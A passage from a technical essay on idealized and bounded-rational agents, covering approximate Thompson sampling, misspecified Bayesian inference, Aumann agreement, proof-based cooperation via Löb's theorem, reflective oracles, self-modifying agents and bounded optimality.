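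The other construction makes the agent explore too little. Suppose the agent models the first arm's mean as the second arm's mean plus an independent difference, so it learns nothing about which arm is better by pulling the second. The first arm is better, but the agent's prior gives probability 0.9 to the second being better. The approximation drops every possibility in which the first arm is better and rescales the rest, so $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ is $\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 0.105. The agent therefore keeps pulling the second arm and loses 0.1 in every round, forever. AIXI with a dogmatic prior was stuck in a similar way, but here the prior is fairly mild. An exact sampler would try the first arm in about one round in ten at first and soon discover that it is better.

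Phan and colleagues also ran simulations with these two arms and a prior that favored the worse one. They tested two approximations, with 4.5 and 0.3 times the standard deviation of the true posterior. Over 1,000 runs of 100 rounds, both led to more regret than exact sampling. But these errors are large, with divergences of about 2 and 1.5, and 100 rounds are too few to show how regret grows in the long run, so only the proof supports the claim that small errors cause linear regret.

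The simulations are more useful for diagnosing why each approximation does badly. Phan and colleagues had one method gather the data and another use those data to choose arms. The wide approximation did no better with data from exact sampling, so its problem was how it chose arms. The narrow approximation did much better with those data, so its problem was the poor data it gathered itself.

Common approximations of the posterior tend to be too narrow. Mean-field variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest distribution in which all unknowns are independent. If the posterior is Gaussian and two unknowns have a correlation of 0.9, the replacement understates the standard deviation of each by more than half. In a bandit test with 50 arms and 3,000 rounds, occasionally pulling random arms lowered regret both for this method and for ensemble sampling, which represents the posterior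 by a small set of models.

### Restoring the guarantee

Phan and colleagues proved a regret guarantee for an agent that sometimes pulls arms at random. In round $t$, the agent pulls a random arm with a probability such as $1/t$ and otherwise uses its approximate posterior. It makes only about 14 random pulls in the first million rounds, but the total grows without limit, so the exact posterior eventually settles on the best arm. If $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ stays below some constant, however large, the approximation must also settle on that arm, and regret grows more slowly than $T$. The proof assumes that rewards come from a known family of distributions, such as Gaussians with a known variance.

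The theorem doesn't specify how much more slowly regret grows. If the divergence can be as large as 1 and the posterior gives the worse of two arms a one-in-a-million chance of being the best, an agent using the approximation may still pull that arm in more than 9% of rounds. Random pulls also don't help when the approximation puts too much weight on bad arms, because more data would not change how the agent chooses.

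A stronger repair is to make the error shrink as data accumulate. Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms*, draw samples with a Langevin algorithm, which repeatedly moves a point towards higher posterior probability and adds random noise. The samples must become more accurate over time because, after $n$ pulls of an arm, the posterior for that arm has a width of order $1/\sqrt n$. A constant number of steps per round is still enough for regret of order $\log T$, because the algorithm starts each round from the previous round's sample, which is already close. One version also uses only a constant amount of data per round. The proof requires log-concave distributions, which have a single peak, whereas the posterior of a neural network usually has many. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025)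 analyzes the sampler as one continuing process, with no separate approximation in each round.

How fast must the error shrink? *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors* (2026) gives an answer for prediction, where the data don't depend on the agent's choices. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the width of the exact posterior in round $t$ and $\alpha_t$ is the error of the approximation, the extra regret is at most of the order of

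$$\sum_t\left(\varepsilon_t\alpha_t+\alpha_t^2\right)$$

If the approximation error and the posterior's width both shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, this sum is about 29 after a million rounds. If the error stays at 0.1, the sum exceeds 10,000. The approximation therefore doesn't have to be very accurate early on, but it has to improve about as fast as the posterior narrows. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and a limited number of parameters, among other conditions.

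*Approximating Bayes in the 21st Century* (Martin, Frazier and Robert, 2021) contrasts two kinds of methods for approximating a posterior. Samplers can make their error arbitrarily small with enough draws. Methods such as variational inference replace the posterior with something simpler and remain approximate however long they run. A guarantee for these methods has to tolerate a constant error.

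*Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2023) presents a bandit algorithm that uses quantiles of the approximate posterior instead of samples. For each arm, it computes a high quantile, a value that the arm's mean probably doesn't exceed, and it pulls the arm with the highest one. When each reward is either 0 or 1, regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\log T$ if two different divergences between the approximate and exact posteriors stay below some constant, however large. Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022) described an earlier version in *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*. It used less extreme quantiles than exact inference would call for, because approximation distorts the extreme ones. In round 10,000, it used the value that cuts off roughly the top 1% of the posterior, while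 the standard method uses the value that cuts off the top 0.01%.

Two divergences are enough because they rule out opposite errors. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, require one from each side of Phan's family, for example

$$\frac12\left(\int\frac{q^2}{p}\,dx-1\right)\le\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac12\left(\int\frac{p^2}{q}\,dx-1\right)\le\epsilon$$

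where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the posterior and the approximation. With $\epsilon=1$, the first condition means that an event with a posterior probability of one in a million has a probability of at most 0.0017 under the approximation. The second means that an event with a posterior probability of 0.1 keeps a probability of at least 0.0033, so the agent can't ignore it completely.

Under such conditions, ordinary Thompson sampling keeps its regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, when expected rewards are a linear function of known features. Only the constants in the bound grow, but the increase can be large. With a Gaussian posterior and the two conditions above, one factor rises from about 6 to about 119. The conditions are also hard to check, since they refer to the exact posterior, which the agent can't compute.

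Bruinsma, Foong and Turner, in *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?*, call the usual arguments for Bayesian methods "practically meaningless" because real inference is approximate. That is too strong for these bandit algorithms, whose regret provably keeps the same growth rate under approximate inference, but it is fair for an approximation whose error nobody has bounded. Bruinsma and colleagues recommend testing such approximations on problems with a known posterior and on data like those the agent will face.

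### When the truth is outside the hypothesis class

So far, the exact posterior has been safe to approximate, but it may not be if the designer shrank the hypothesis class to save computation and left out the true hypothesis.

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent believes that its probability of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75, and starts with even odds between the two. Each head triples the odds on 0.75, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100. If heads are ahead by that much, the agent's odds on 0.75 are about $3^{100}$, or more than $10^{47}$ to one, and it will pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads and is worth only 50 cents. If tails later lead by as much, it becomes just as sure of the other false hypothesis. Its regret against the better of the two hypotheses is still at most 1 bit, but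 both are poor standards to compare it with.

Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 that Bayesian inference can fail to find the best hypothesis in a class, even when there is one. In one of their experiments, a Bayesian method had to predict one number from another using polynomials of up to degree 50. The class included the correct curve, a flat line at zero, but the models wrongly assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere. About half of the data points lay exactly on the line at a single spot, and the rest were noisy.

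The method did well when given only the noisy points, but it fitted a wildly curved line when the data also included points without noise, which ought to make the problem easier. Across the experiments, more data moved the posterior towards worse models with more parameters.

This is consistent with the regret bound for mixtures, which concerns the logarithmic loss of the average prediction. That loss can be much lower than the loss of any single model in the mixture. An equal mixture of the two biased coins, for instance, gives the correct probabilities for a fair coin. Grünwald and van Ommen found that the posterior favored models that were individually poor but whose average had a low logarithmic loss. An agent that needs a good regression curve, or acts on a single model drawn from the posterior, doesn't benefit from the average's low loss.

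Their repair weakens the influence of the data by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$, the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(h\mid d)\;\propto\;P(d\mid h)^{\eta}\,P(h)$$

In the coin example with a lead of 100, $\eta=0.01$ reduces the odds from $3^{100}$ to 3, so the agent predicts the leading side with probability 0.625. But such a small $\eta$ also slows learning when one of the hypotheses is true. If the coin lands heads 75% of the time, the expected lead after 100 tosses is 50, and the odds on the true hypothesis would be only about 1.7 to one. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore choose $\eta$ from the data, by testing how well individual models drawn from the posterior predict each new observation. In their experiments this largely prevented the failure.

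Bruinsma and colleagues object that this repair obscures what the likelihood means and gives up the arguments that justify Bayes' rule. Still, a weakened posterior can keep some guarantees for action. *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors* (2026) bounds the regret of Thompson sampling with a fixed $\eta$ below 1, if the prior puts enough weight near the truth. Because of this condition, the bound is less useful when the truth is far from everything in the class.

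### Opposite conclusions from nearly identical models

In 2015, Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan published a proof of a more general negative result, which they call brittleness. It applies to continuous quantities when models count as close if they agree on finitely many averages, or when they count as close if their total variation distance is small, meaning that they give nearly the same probability to every event. Under either definition, two people with arbitrarily close models can reach opposite conclusions from the same data, and a slight change to a model can produce almost any conclusion.

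In a simplified example, two hypotheses start with equal probability. The data are 30 measurements with ten possible values each, and they have a probability of $10^{-30}$ under the first hypothesis and $10^{-32}$ under the second. The first is therefore about 99% probable. This conclusion reverses if we change the second hypothesis so that, with a probability of one in a billion, it produces exactly these 30 measurements. The change alters no event's probability by more than one in a billion, but it makes the data about $10^{21}$ times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first.

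One objection is that whoever makes this change has to know the data in advance, because for almost any other data the altered model leads to nearly the same conclusion as the original. The example therefore shows that a harmful error can exist, but not that a designer is likely to make it by accident.

Another objection is that total variation is the wrong measure of closeness for an agent that conditions on improbable data. The change in the example is tiny in absolute terms but multiplies the probability of the data by about $10^{23}$. If two models never differ by more than a factor of $1+\delta$ in the probability they give to any complete data set, the odds between two hypotheses can change by at most a factor of $(1+\delta)^2$, so the brittleness disappears.

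This stricter kind of closeness is hard to achieve with a lot of data, because errors in the probabilities of single observations multiply. If a model overstates the probability of each observation by 1% under one hypothesis and is exact under its rival, then after 1,000 observations its odds on the first hypothesis are too high by a factor of about 21,000.

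## Agents that reason about themselves and one another

An agent's hypothesis class is especially likely to leave out the truth when the world contains other agents. Their actions depend on what they expect, and they may be trying to predict the agent that is predicting them. An agent that can rewrite its own program has a similar problem, because it has to predict a later version of itself. Ideal agents can nevertheless provably reach agreement, cooperate, learn to play well against each other and preserve their goals.

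### Agreement between honest Bayesians

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesian agents with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the agents have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that both agents know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on.

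Agents can reach this point by taking turns announcing their estimates. Suppose two fair coin tosses determine $x$ and $y$, each 0 or 1. Alice sees only $x$, Bob sees only $y$, and both want to estimate $(2x+y)/3$. If $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 0, Alice's estimate is 0.83 and Bob's is 0.33. Alice announces hers first. She would have announced 0.17 if $x$ had been 0, so Bob now knows that $x$ is 1 and revises his estimate to 0.67. When he announces his new estimate, Alice works out that $y$ is 0 and revises hers to 0.67 as well.

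Aumann's theorem sets no limit on how long such a conversation may take, and agents who know thousands of facts might have to exchange nearly all of them. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved that they don't. If two agents take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1, they come within $\varepsilon$ of each other, with probability at least $1-\delta$ under their shared prior, after at most

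$$\frac{1}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

messages. For $\varepsilon=\delta=1/4$ this is 64 messages, and for $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$ it is 1,000. The number doesn't depend on how much the agents know.

The proof tracks the average square of the latest estimate. After a message, the listener combines the speaker's estimate with its own evidence. The speaker expects the listener's new estimate to equal its own on average, but it can be higher or lower. If 0.5 becomes 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, the average stays at 0.5 while the average square rises from 0.25 to 0.26. As long as the agents differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$, every message raises the average square by more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. The average square can't exceed 1, so there can be at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ such messages.

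An exact estimate may have infinitely many digits, but Aaronson shows that two-bit messages are enough. With these messages, the bound in his proof is about 3,000 times as large, though he did not try to reduce that constant.

Limited computation causes more trouble than limited communication. Aaronson gives each agent two subroutines. One computes the quantity being estimated for any state of the world, and the other draws random states that fit the agent's initial evidence. Estimates from random draws are slightly wrong, and even a tiny error can change a message if the exact estimate lies on the boundary between two messages. His agents therefore add random noise to what they send, which hides the errors. Even an observer with unlimited computation, who knew all their evidence and read the whole conversation, could not reliably tell them from perfect Bayesians.

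The number of subroutine calls depends only on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, but it is exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$. That expression equals 262,144 when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 1/4, and a billion when they are both 0.1. Aaronson says the procedure isn't practical, though he expects others can improve it considerably.

The second subroutine also assumes that a hard problem has been solved. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) describes Aaronson's result as a reduction from taking part in the conversation to computing and sampling from correct posterior distributions. An agent that could always do this quickly could also approximate any conditional probability in a Bayesian network, which is intractable in general. The paper instead gives protocols that run in polynomial time and make no assumptions about how the data arise. These protocols yield bounds like Aaronson's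 when the agents are Bayesians with a common prior, so agreement doesn't require ideal inference.

Agreement also doesn't imply that the agents are right. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a different fair coin toss and want to know whether the two results differ. Each gives this a probability of 1/2 whatever they see, so they agree immediately and learn nothing from each other's estimates, although together they have enough information to be certain. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the agreed estimate is approximately correct.

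Aaronson concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, and that disputes between honest, rational people must therefore come from differences in their priors. The guarantee is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the probability $1-\delta$ is calculated from the shared prior. If both agents considered the actual world extremely unlikely, they may take much longer to agree.

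Aaronson's bound grows in proportion to $Nd^2$ for $N$ agents in a network where a message between any two agents takes at most $d$ steps. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), by Aran Nayebi, extends this kind of complexity analysis to agreement between people and AI systems. A common prior is a particularly strong assumption in that setting, since there is little reason to expect a person and a trained model to start from the same probabilities.

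### Cooperation by proof

Agents with the same beliefs can still have conflicting interests. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so two ideal players who choose independently both defect and get 1 each.

Players can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if they are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both designers submit it, both programs cooperate, and neither designer can gain by switching to another program. But adding even a comment to one copy makes both programs defect.

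*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Bárász and colleagues, replaces the comparison of code with a proof about behavior. Their program FairBot looks for a proof, in the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. If the axioms prove only true statements about the programs, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

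Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although they seem to wait for each other forever. They cooperate because of a theorem in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports putting a version of this problem to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

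Here $\Box p$ means that $p$ has a proof. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves $\Box p\to p$ also proves $p$. For the two FairBots, let $p$ be the sentence "both cooperate". If $p$ had a proof, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and would then cooperate itself, so $p$ would be true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this implication, $\Box p\to p$, so by Löb's theorem they also prove $p$.

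The theorem itself has a short proof, which the system can carry out:

1. Build a sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent to "if $\psi$ has a proof, then $p$". Logicians construct such sentences with the method behind Gödel's incompleteness theorems.
2. Suppose $\psi$ has a proof. Then "if $\psi$ has a proof, then $p$" has one too. The system can also check the proof of $\psi$, so it can prove that $\psi$ has a proof. Together these give a proof of $p$.
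3. By assumption, $p$ is true if it has a proof. So if $\psi$ has a proof, then $p$.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is equivalent to $\psi$, so steps 1 to 3 amount to a proof of $\psi$.
5. Therefore $\psi$ has a proof, and by step 3, $p$ follows.

A real program can't search through proofs of unlimited length. Critch limits FairBot to proofs of at most $k$ characters and repeats the argument while tracking the length of every proof. Combining two proofs adds a constant number of characters. Applying a general statement to a particular $k$ requires writing $k$, which takes about $\log_2 k$ binary digits. If a proof has $n$ characters, proving that it exists takes up to $\mathcal E(n)$ characters, and Critch expects $\mathcal E(n)$ to grow in proportion to $n$ in well-designed theorem provers.

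In his version of the theorem, the system has to prove for every $k$ that $p(k)$ is true if $p(k)$ has a proof of at most $f(k)$ characters. If $f(k)$ grows faster than $\mathcal E(c\log k)$ for every constant $c$, the system proves $p(k)$ for all $k$ above some threshold $\hat k$. FairBot easily meets this growth condition when $\mathcal E$ is linear, since its limit on proof length is $f(k) = k$.

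The proof that two FairBots cooperate then needs only a constant number of characters plus about $\log_2 k$. If the constant were 10,000, the proof would take about 10,014 characters for a limit of $k = 20{,}000$ and 10,020 for a limit of a million. But Critch proves only that a threshold exists. *Math for AI safety* lists finding its size and checking one of the theorem's conditions for a specific proof system as open problems. It also reports that Duclaux and colleagues have used the proof language Lean 4 to formalize proof-based cooperation and check the reasoning by computer.

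A short proof can still take a very long time to find. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) analyzes programs that search for proofs by trying every possible string in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about $10^{16,990}$ strings of 10,000 characters. Critch and his co-authors expect their results to hold for provers that search more cleverly, but the length of a proof alone doesn't usefully limit the time needed to find it.

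FairBot is protected against exploitation at any limit on proof length, because it defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. A low limit can make it miss the benefits of cooperation but can't make it cooperate with a defector. Critch and colleagues also study the opposite design, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. With a limit of 10 characters, this program cooperates even with one that always defects, because no proof of the defection is short enough, but with a limit of a billion it finds a proof and defects.

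Two copies of this second design defect against each other if their limit is high enough, even though the design looks more generous than FairBot. Let $p$ now be "both defect". A short enough proof of $p$ would make both programs defect, which would make $p$ true, so the bounded version of Löb's theorem again yields $p$. A designer who predicted the outcomes from the two programs' default actions would therefore get both wrong.

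Critch extends the cooperation result to programs with different code. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and must raise its limit on proof length when the other's code is longer. If both limits are high enough, the programs cooperate. Bárász and colleagues described other kinds of proof-based agents. Critch and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing results in logic are enough to build bounded versions of all of them.

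A program can also simulate its opponent instead of proving things about it. For example, it can cooperate with a probability of 5%, and otherwise run its opponent's code and copy the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but the chain ends after 20 programs on average, and both cooperate. Supporters consider this more robust than proofs based on Löb's theorem. Critch and colleagues argue that proof search can be more efficient if it first tries the hypotheses that would end the circular reasoning.

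### Learning to play against an equal

Players that can't read each other's code have to learn from each other's moves. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. This condition holds if each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

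This condition is hard to satisfy because a player's best strategy depends on its whole hypothesis class. If the class contains every strategy that runs within a certain time, the player has to average over all of them to find its best response, which generally takes longer than the limit. Its own strategy is then outside the class, so an opponent who reasons in the same way has no hypothesis that describes it. A class of all computable strategies has the same problem, because no program can compute the average over all of them.

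AIXI predicts with a mixture of semicomputable environments. Its own choices are not computable, and a world that contains a second AIXI is in general not semicomputable, so such a world generally falls outside the mixture. AIXI's guarantees therefore don't apply to a game between two copies of AIXI.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, solves the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that takes a program and a number $p$ and reports whether the program prints 1 with a probability greater than $p$. The program can make random choices and can itself consult the oracle.

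The oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly the threshold $p$, which prevents a paradox. Otherwise, a program could query whether it will print 1 with a probability above 1/2 and then do the opposite, making either answer wrong. If the oracle instead answers "yes" half the time, the program prints 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of answers is consistent for all programs at once, much as Brouwer's theorem guarantees suitable prices for a logical inductor.

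The hypothesis class now consists of all environments that a program with access to the oracle can compute. An agent that is optimal for this class can find its best action by querying the oracle about which of its options is worth more. The agent is therefore also a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class.

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. A predictable player loses, and in the only equilibrium both players choose at random with equal probabilities. If both players use the oracle and each expects the other to choose this way, the two sides of the coin have equal value for them, and the oracle's random answer determines which side each shows. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth and colleagues find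 it particularly surprising that such equilibria arise, since nothing requires a Bayesian player to randomize.

Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game and have suitable beliefs over this class converge to an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. If they don't know the rules, a Bayesian player can keep playing badly for the same reason that AIXI can avoid the better lever forever. Players who use Thompson sampling converge to an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium even without knowing the rules, for every $\varepsilon$ above zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that this doesn't make them cooperate. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and which equilibrium the players reach depends on their priors and on chance.

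No computer can implement a reflective oracle, and the 2016 paper calls its solution purely theoretical, but it proves that the class allows computable approximations. Wyeth and colleagues make this more precise by finding, for any computable game, a class of limit-computable strategies that contains a grain of truth. Some of these strategies converge to an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium even if the players don't know the game. Playing well against equals is therefore no further from computable than Solomonoff's predictions, and it has the same weakness when a player has to move by a deadline.

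In all these results, a player treats its own choice as separate from the world it predicts. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, agents instead use a single mixture to predict both their observations and their own actions, whereas Self-AIXI uses two independent mixtures. When an agent with a single mixture considers an action, it can revise its beliefs about other agents that run similar algorithms.

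An agent's choice in the prisoner's dilemma can depend on whether it thinks the other player's choice is related to its own. If the agent thinks the other player will cooperate with probability $c$ whatever it does, cooperating is worth $2c$ and defecting is worth $2c+1$, so it defects. If it thinks the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability $q$, cooperating is worth $2q$ and defecting is worth $3-2q$, so cooperating is better when $q$ is above 3/4.

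Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence in this way. Critch makes the related point that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates, so a program cannot secretly gain by defecting at the last moment. But FairBot needs only a finite proof, whereas the universal version of the embedded agent starts from a Solomonoff prior and is as incomputable as AIXI.

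### Self-modification

An agent that can change its own program might change its goals. Suppose an agent that values clean rooms can rewrite itself to assign the highest utility to every room, clean or dirty. It would accept the change if it judged it by the new utility function, but it would decline if it used its present one, because it would predict that its successor would stop cleaning.

Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that an ideal agent of the second kind loses nothing by being able to modify itself. In their model, the agent's choice at step $t$ has two parts:

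$$a_t=(\breve a_t,\;\pi_{t+1})$$

The first part, $\breve a_t$, is what the agent does in the world, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy it will use to make the next choice. An agent that keeps $\pi_{t+1}=\pi_t$ doesn't modify itself. The agent's beliefs and utilities depend only on what happens in the world, so it neither likes nor dislikes modification for its own sake. A perfect maximizer may still change its policy, but its later policies have the same expected value as the original one.

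Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this guarantee fails for an agent that is only nearly optimal. Utility here works like reward in the simulation lemma, with discount factor $\gamma$. At the start, the expected value of its choice is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best possible. By step $t$, the value it can expect from then on may have fallen below that of its original policy by as much as

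$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The proof is short. If the agent loses $\Delta$ of future value at step $t$, the loss discounted to step 1 is $\gamma^{t-1}\Delta$. The agent was within $\varepsilon$ of the best at step 1, so $\gamma^{t-1}\Delta$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and $\Delta$ is at most $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. The second term is the highest value any agent can have.

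With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the highest value is 100, so the permitted loss starts at 0.01% of the highest value. It grows tenfold about every 229 steps and reaches 100 after 917 steps.

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that really does this badly. At every step, it can take an action worth 1 or an action worth 0. Each of its policies selects the next policy on a list, and the policies take the action worth 1 up to a certain step and the action worth 0 from then on. With the numbers above, the change can come at step 918, because everything after that step is worth less than 0.01 in total when valued from the start. The agent therefore never makes an error that looks large from step 1, even though it eventually earns nothing.

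Imperfect knowledge doesn't have this effect. The table shows Tětek and colleagues' upper bounds on how much future value, out of 100, different agents can lose when $\gamma=0.99$.

| Agent | At the first step | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| near-optimal choices ($\varepsilon=0.01$), no self-modification | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| near-optimal choices ($\varepsilon=0.01$), self-modification | 0.01 | 100 |
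| perfect choices, utility function wrong by up to 0.01 per step | 2 | 2 |
| perfect choices, 0.005 of probability misplaced per step | 66 | 66 |

The last figure matches the loss that the improved simulation lemma allows for the same error. An agent that is wrong about the world or about the right goals can do badly from the start. But because it optimizes perfectly by its own standards, it will never replace its policy with one it considers worse, and its losses don't grow.

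How much the deterioration matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers really care that much less about later steps, they have lost only $\varepsilon$. But if they introduced discounting because planning far ahead takes too much computation, they may lose almost everything they wanted. This is a worst-case result, and it assumes that the agent can adopt any policy at any time and that nobody corrects it. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would deteriorate this much.

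A cautious agent might demand a proof that its successor's reasoning is reliable before handing over control. Löb's theorem makes this difficult if the successor uses the same axioms. It implies that if the agent could prove from those axioms, for each sentence, that the sentence is true if it is provable from them, then the agent could prove every sentence, including false ones. The agent would have to accept a successor with weaker axioms or settle for less than proof, such as the trust a logical inductor has in its own later probabilities.

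Tětek and colleagues also ask whether an agent that knew how unreliable its own choices are would be more reluctant to modify itself. They doubt that this knowledge alone would help, because the agent would reason about it with the same imperfect procedure.

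## Bounded optimality: ideals defined for a given machine

A designer can compare the programs an agent's machine could run and install the one that performs best in a given environment, instead of relying on the agent to examine its own reasoning. That program is called bounded-optimal for that machine and environment. This ideal takes the machine's limits on computation into account, so a limited machine can meet it exactly.

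### From satisficing to the best program

Herbert Simon's alternative to perfect rationality was satisficing, which means taking the first option that reaches a preset aspiration level. Suppose offers for a house are equally likely to fall anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000, and waiting for each new offer costs $2,000. If the seller has an offer of $280,000, one more offer would improve on it by $2,000 on average, which equals the cost of waiting. The best rule is therefore to accept the first offer of at least $280,000. Russell and Subramanian explain in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but they took the rest of the agent's design as fixed.

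In 1971 I. J. Good proposed "type II rationality", which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II rational chess program with a time limit would examine the positions that lead to the best move it could find in time. But working out which positions to examine may take more computation than choosing a move.

Russell and Subramanian therefore optimize over programs, which are what a designer actually controls:

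$$l^{*}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal L_M}\;\sum_{e}p(e)\,U_M(l,e)$$

Here $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal L_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $p(e)$ is the probability the designer gives to environment $e$. $U_M(l,e)$ is the utility of everything that happens when $M$ runs program $l$ in $e$. The environment keeps changing while the program computes, so $U_M$ already includes any utility lost to slow thinking. A chess program that searches to the end of the game would choose the right move, but it might take $10^{50}$ times too long and lose on time.

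A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ different programs. Because this number is finite, at least one of them has the best expected chess score under tournament rules. Any such program is bounded-optimal for this computer, but the definition does not provide a way to find one.

### A mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian found provably bounded-optimal programs for a much simpler task, in which a machine reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The machine can run several recognition procedures in turn. When it receives a signal that the next letter is about to arrive, it has to act at once to avoid a jam, so it uses the result of the best procedure it has finished.

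Suppose three procedures differ in speed and in quality, which is the probability of choosing the right bin. The fast one takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds and has 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and has 0.7. The signal is equally likely to come at any moment in the first 10 seconds. If the machine runs the fast procedure and then the medium one, its quality is 0.2 for signals between 2 and 7 seconds and 0.5 for later ones, so its average quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

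| Program | Average quality |
|---|---|
| fast only | 0.16 |
| slow only | 0.21 |
| fast, then slow | 0.21 |
| medium only | 0.25 |
| fast, then medium | 0.25 |

No program does better than 0.25, so the machine gains nothing from its most accurate procedure. If the signal always came after exactly 8 seconds, running only the slow procedure would be best.

In a simulation, Russell and Subramanian gave the sorter 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. Even if the networks run in order of quality, there are more than a trillion ways to choose which ones to include. Their algorithm finds the best choice in on the order of a million steps. At six letters a minute, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware, and its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable. The size of the gain depends on an assumed curve relating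 accuracy to running time, so a real sorter might gain more or less.

Small errors in the designer's knowledge also weaken the guarantee only slightly. If the qualities of the learned procedures are within $\epsilon$ of the best for their running times, and the designer's estimates of those qualities are off by at most $\epsilon_q$, the resulting program loses at most $\epsilon+2\epsilon_q$. For example, if $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\epsilon_q=0.005$, the loss is at most 0.02.

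### Optimality up to a constant factor

The strictly best program can depend on tiny details of the machine. Computer scientists usually avoid this problem by ignoring constant factors in running time, and Russell and Subramanian do something similar. They call a program $l$ asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every $n>n_0$,

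$$V^{*}(l,kM,n)\;\ge\;V^{*}(l',M,n)$$

where $kM$ is a machine $k$ times as fast as $M$, and $V^{*}$ is a program's worst result in environments of complexity $n$. The program only needs a faster machine to match every rival. This is useful only if $k$ is small. Hutter's AIXItl also needs a fixed multiple of its rivals' time, but the multiple is far too large to be practical.

With this weaker standard, one program can serve for every pattern of deadlines. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on, and acts on the best answer it has when the actual deadline arrives. Suppose a rival program needs $t$ seconds to reach its answer. The first deadline in the sequence that is at least $t$ is less than $2t$, and all the runs through that one take less than $4t$ in total. On a machine four times as fast, they finish within $t$ seconds,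 with an answer at least as good as the rival's.

With the three procedures above, this program runs the fast procedure twice and then the slow one. On the faster machine, it produces an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. Its average quality is about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. The best program written for the faster machine reaches about 0.58, so the general-purpose design loses little quality here.

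If there is no deadline but each second of delay reduces utility, the doubling program has no way to determine when to stop. In this case, Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level, much as in Simon's satisficing.

### One and done

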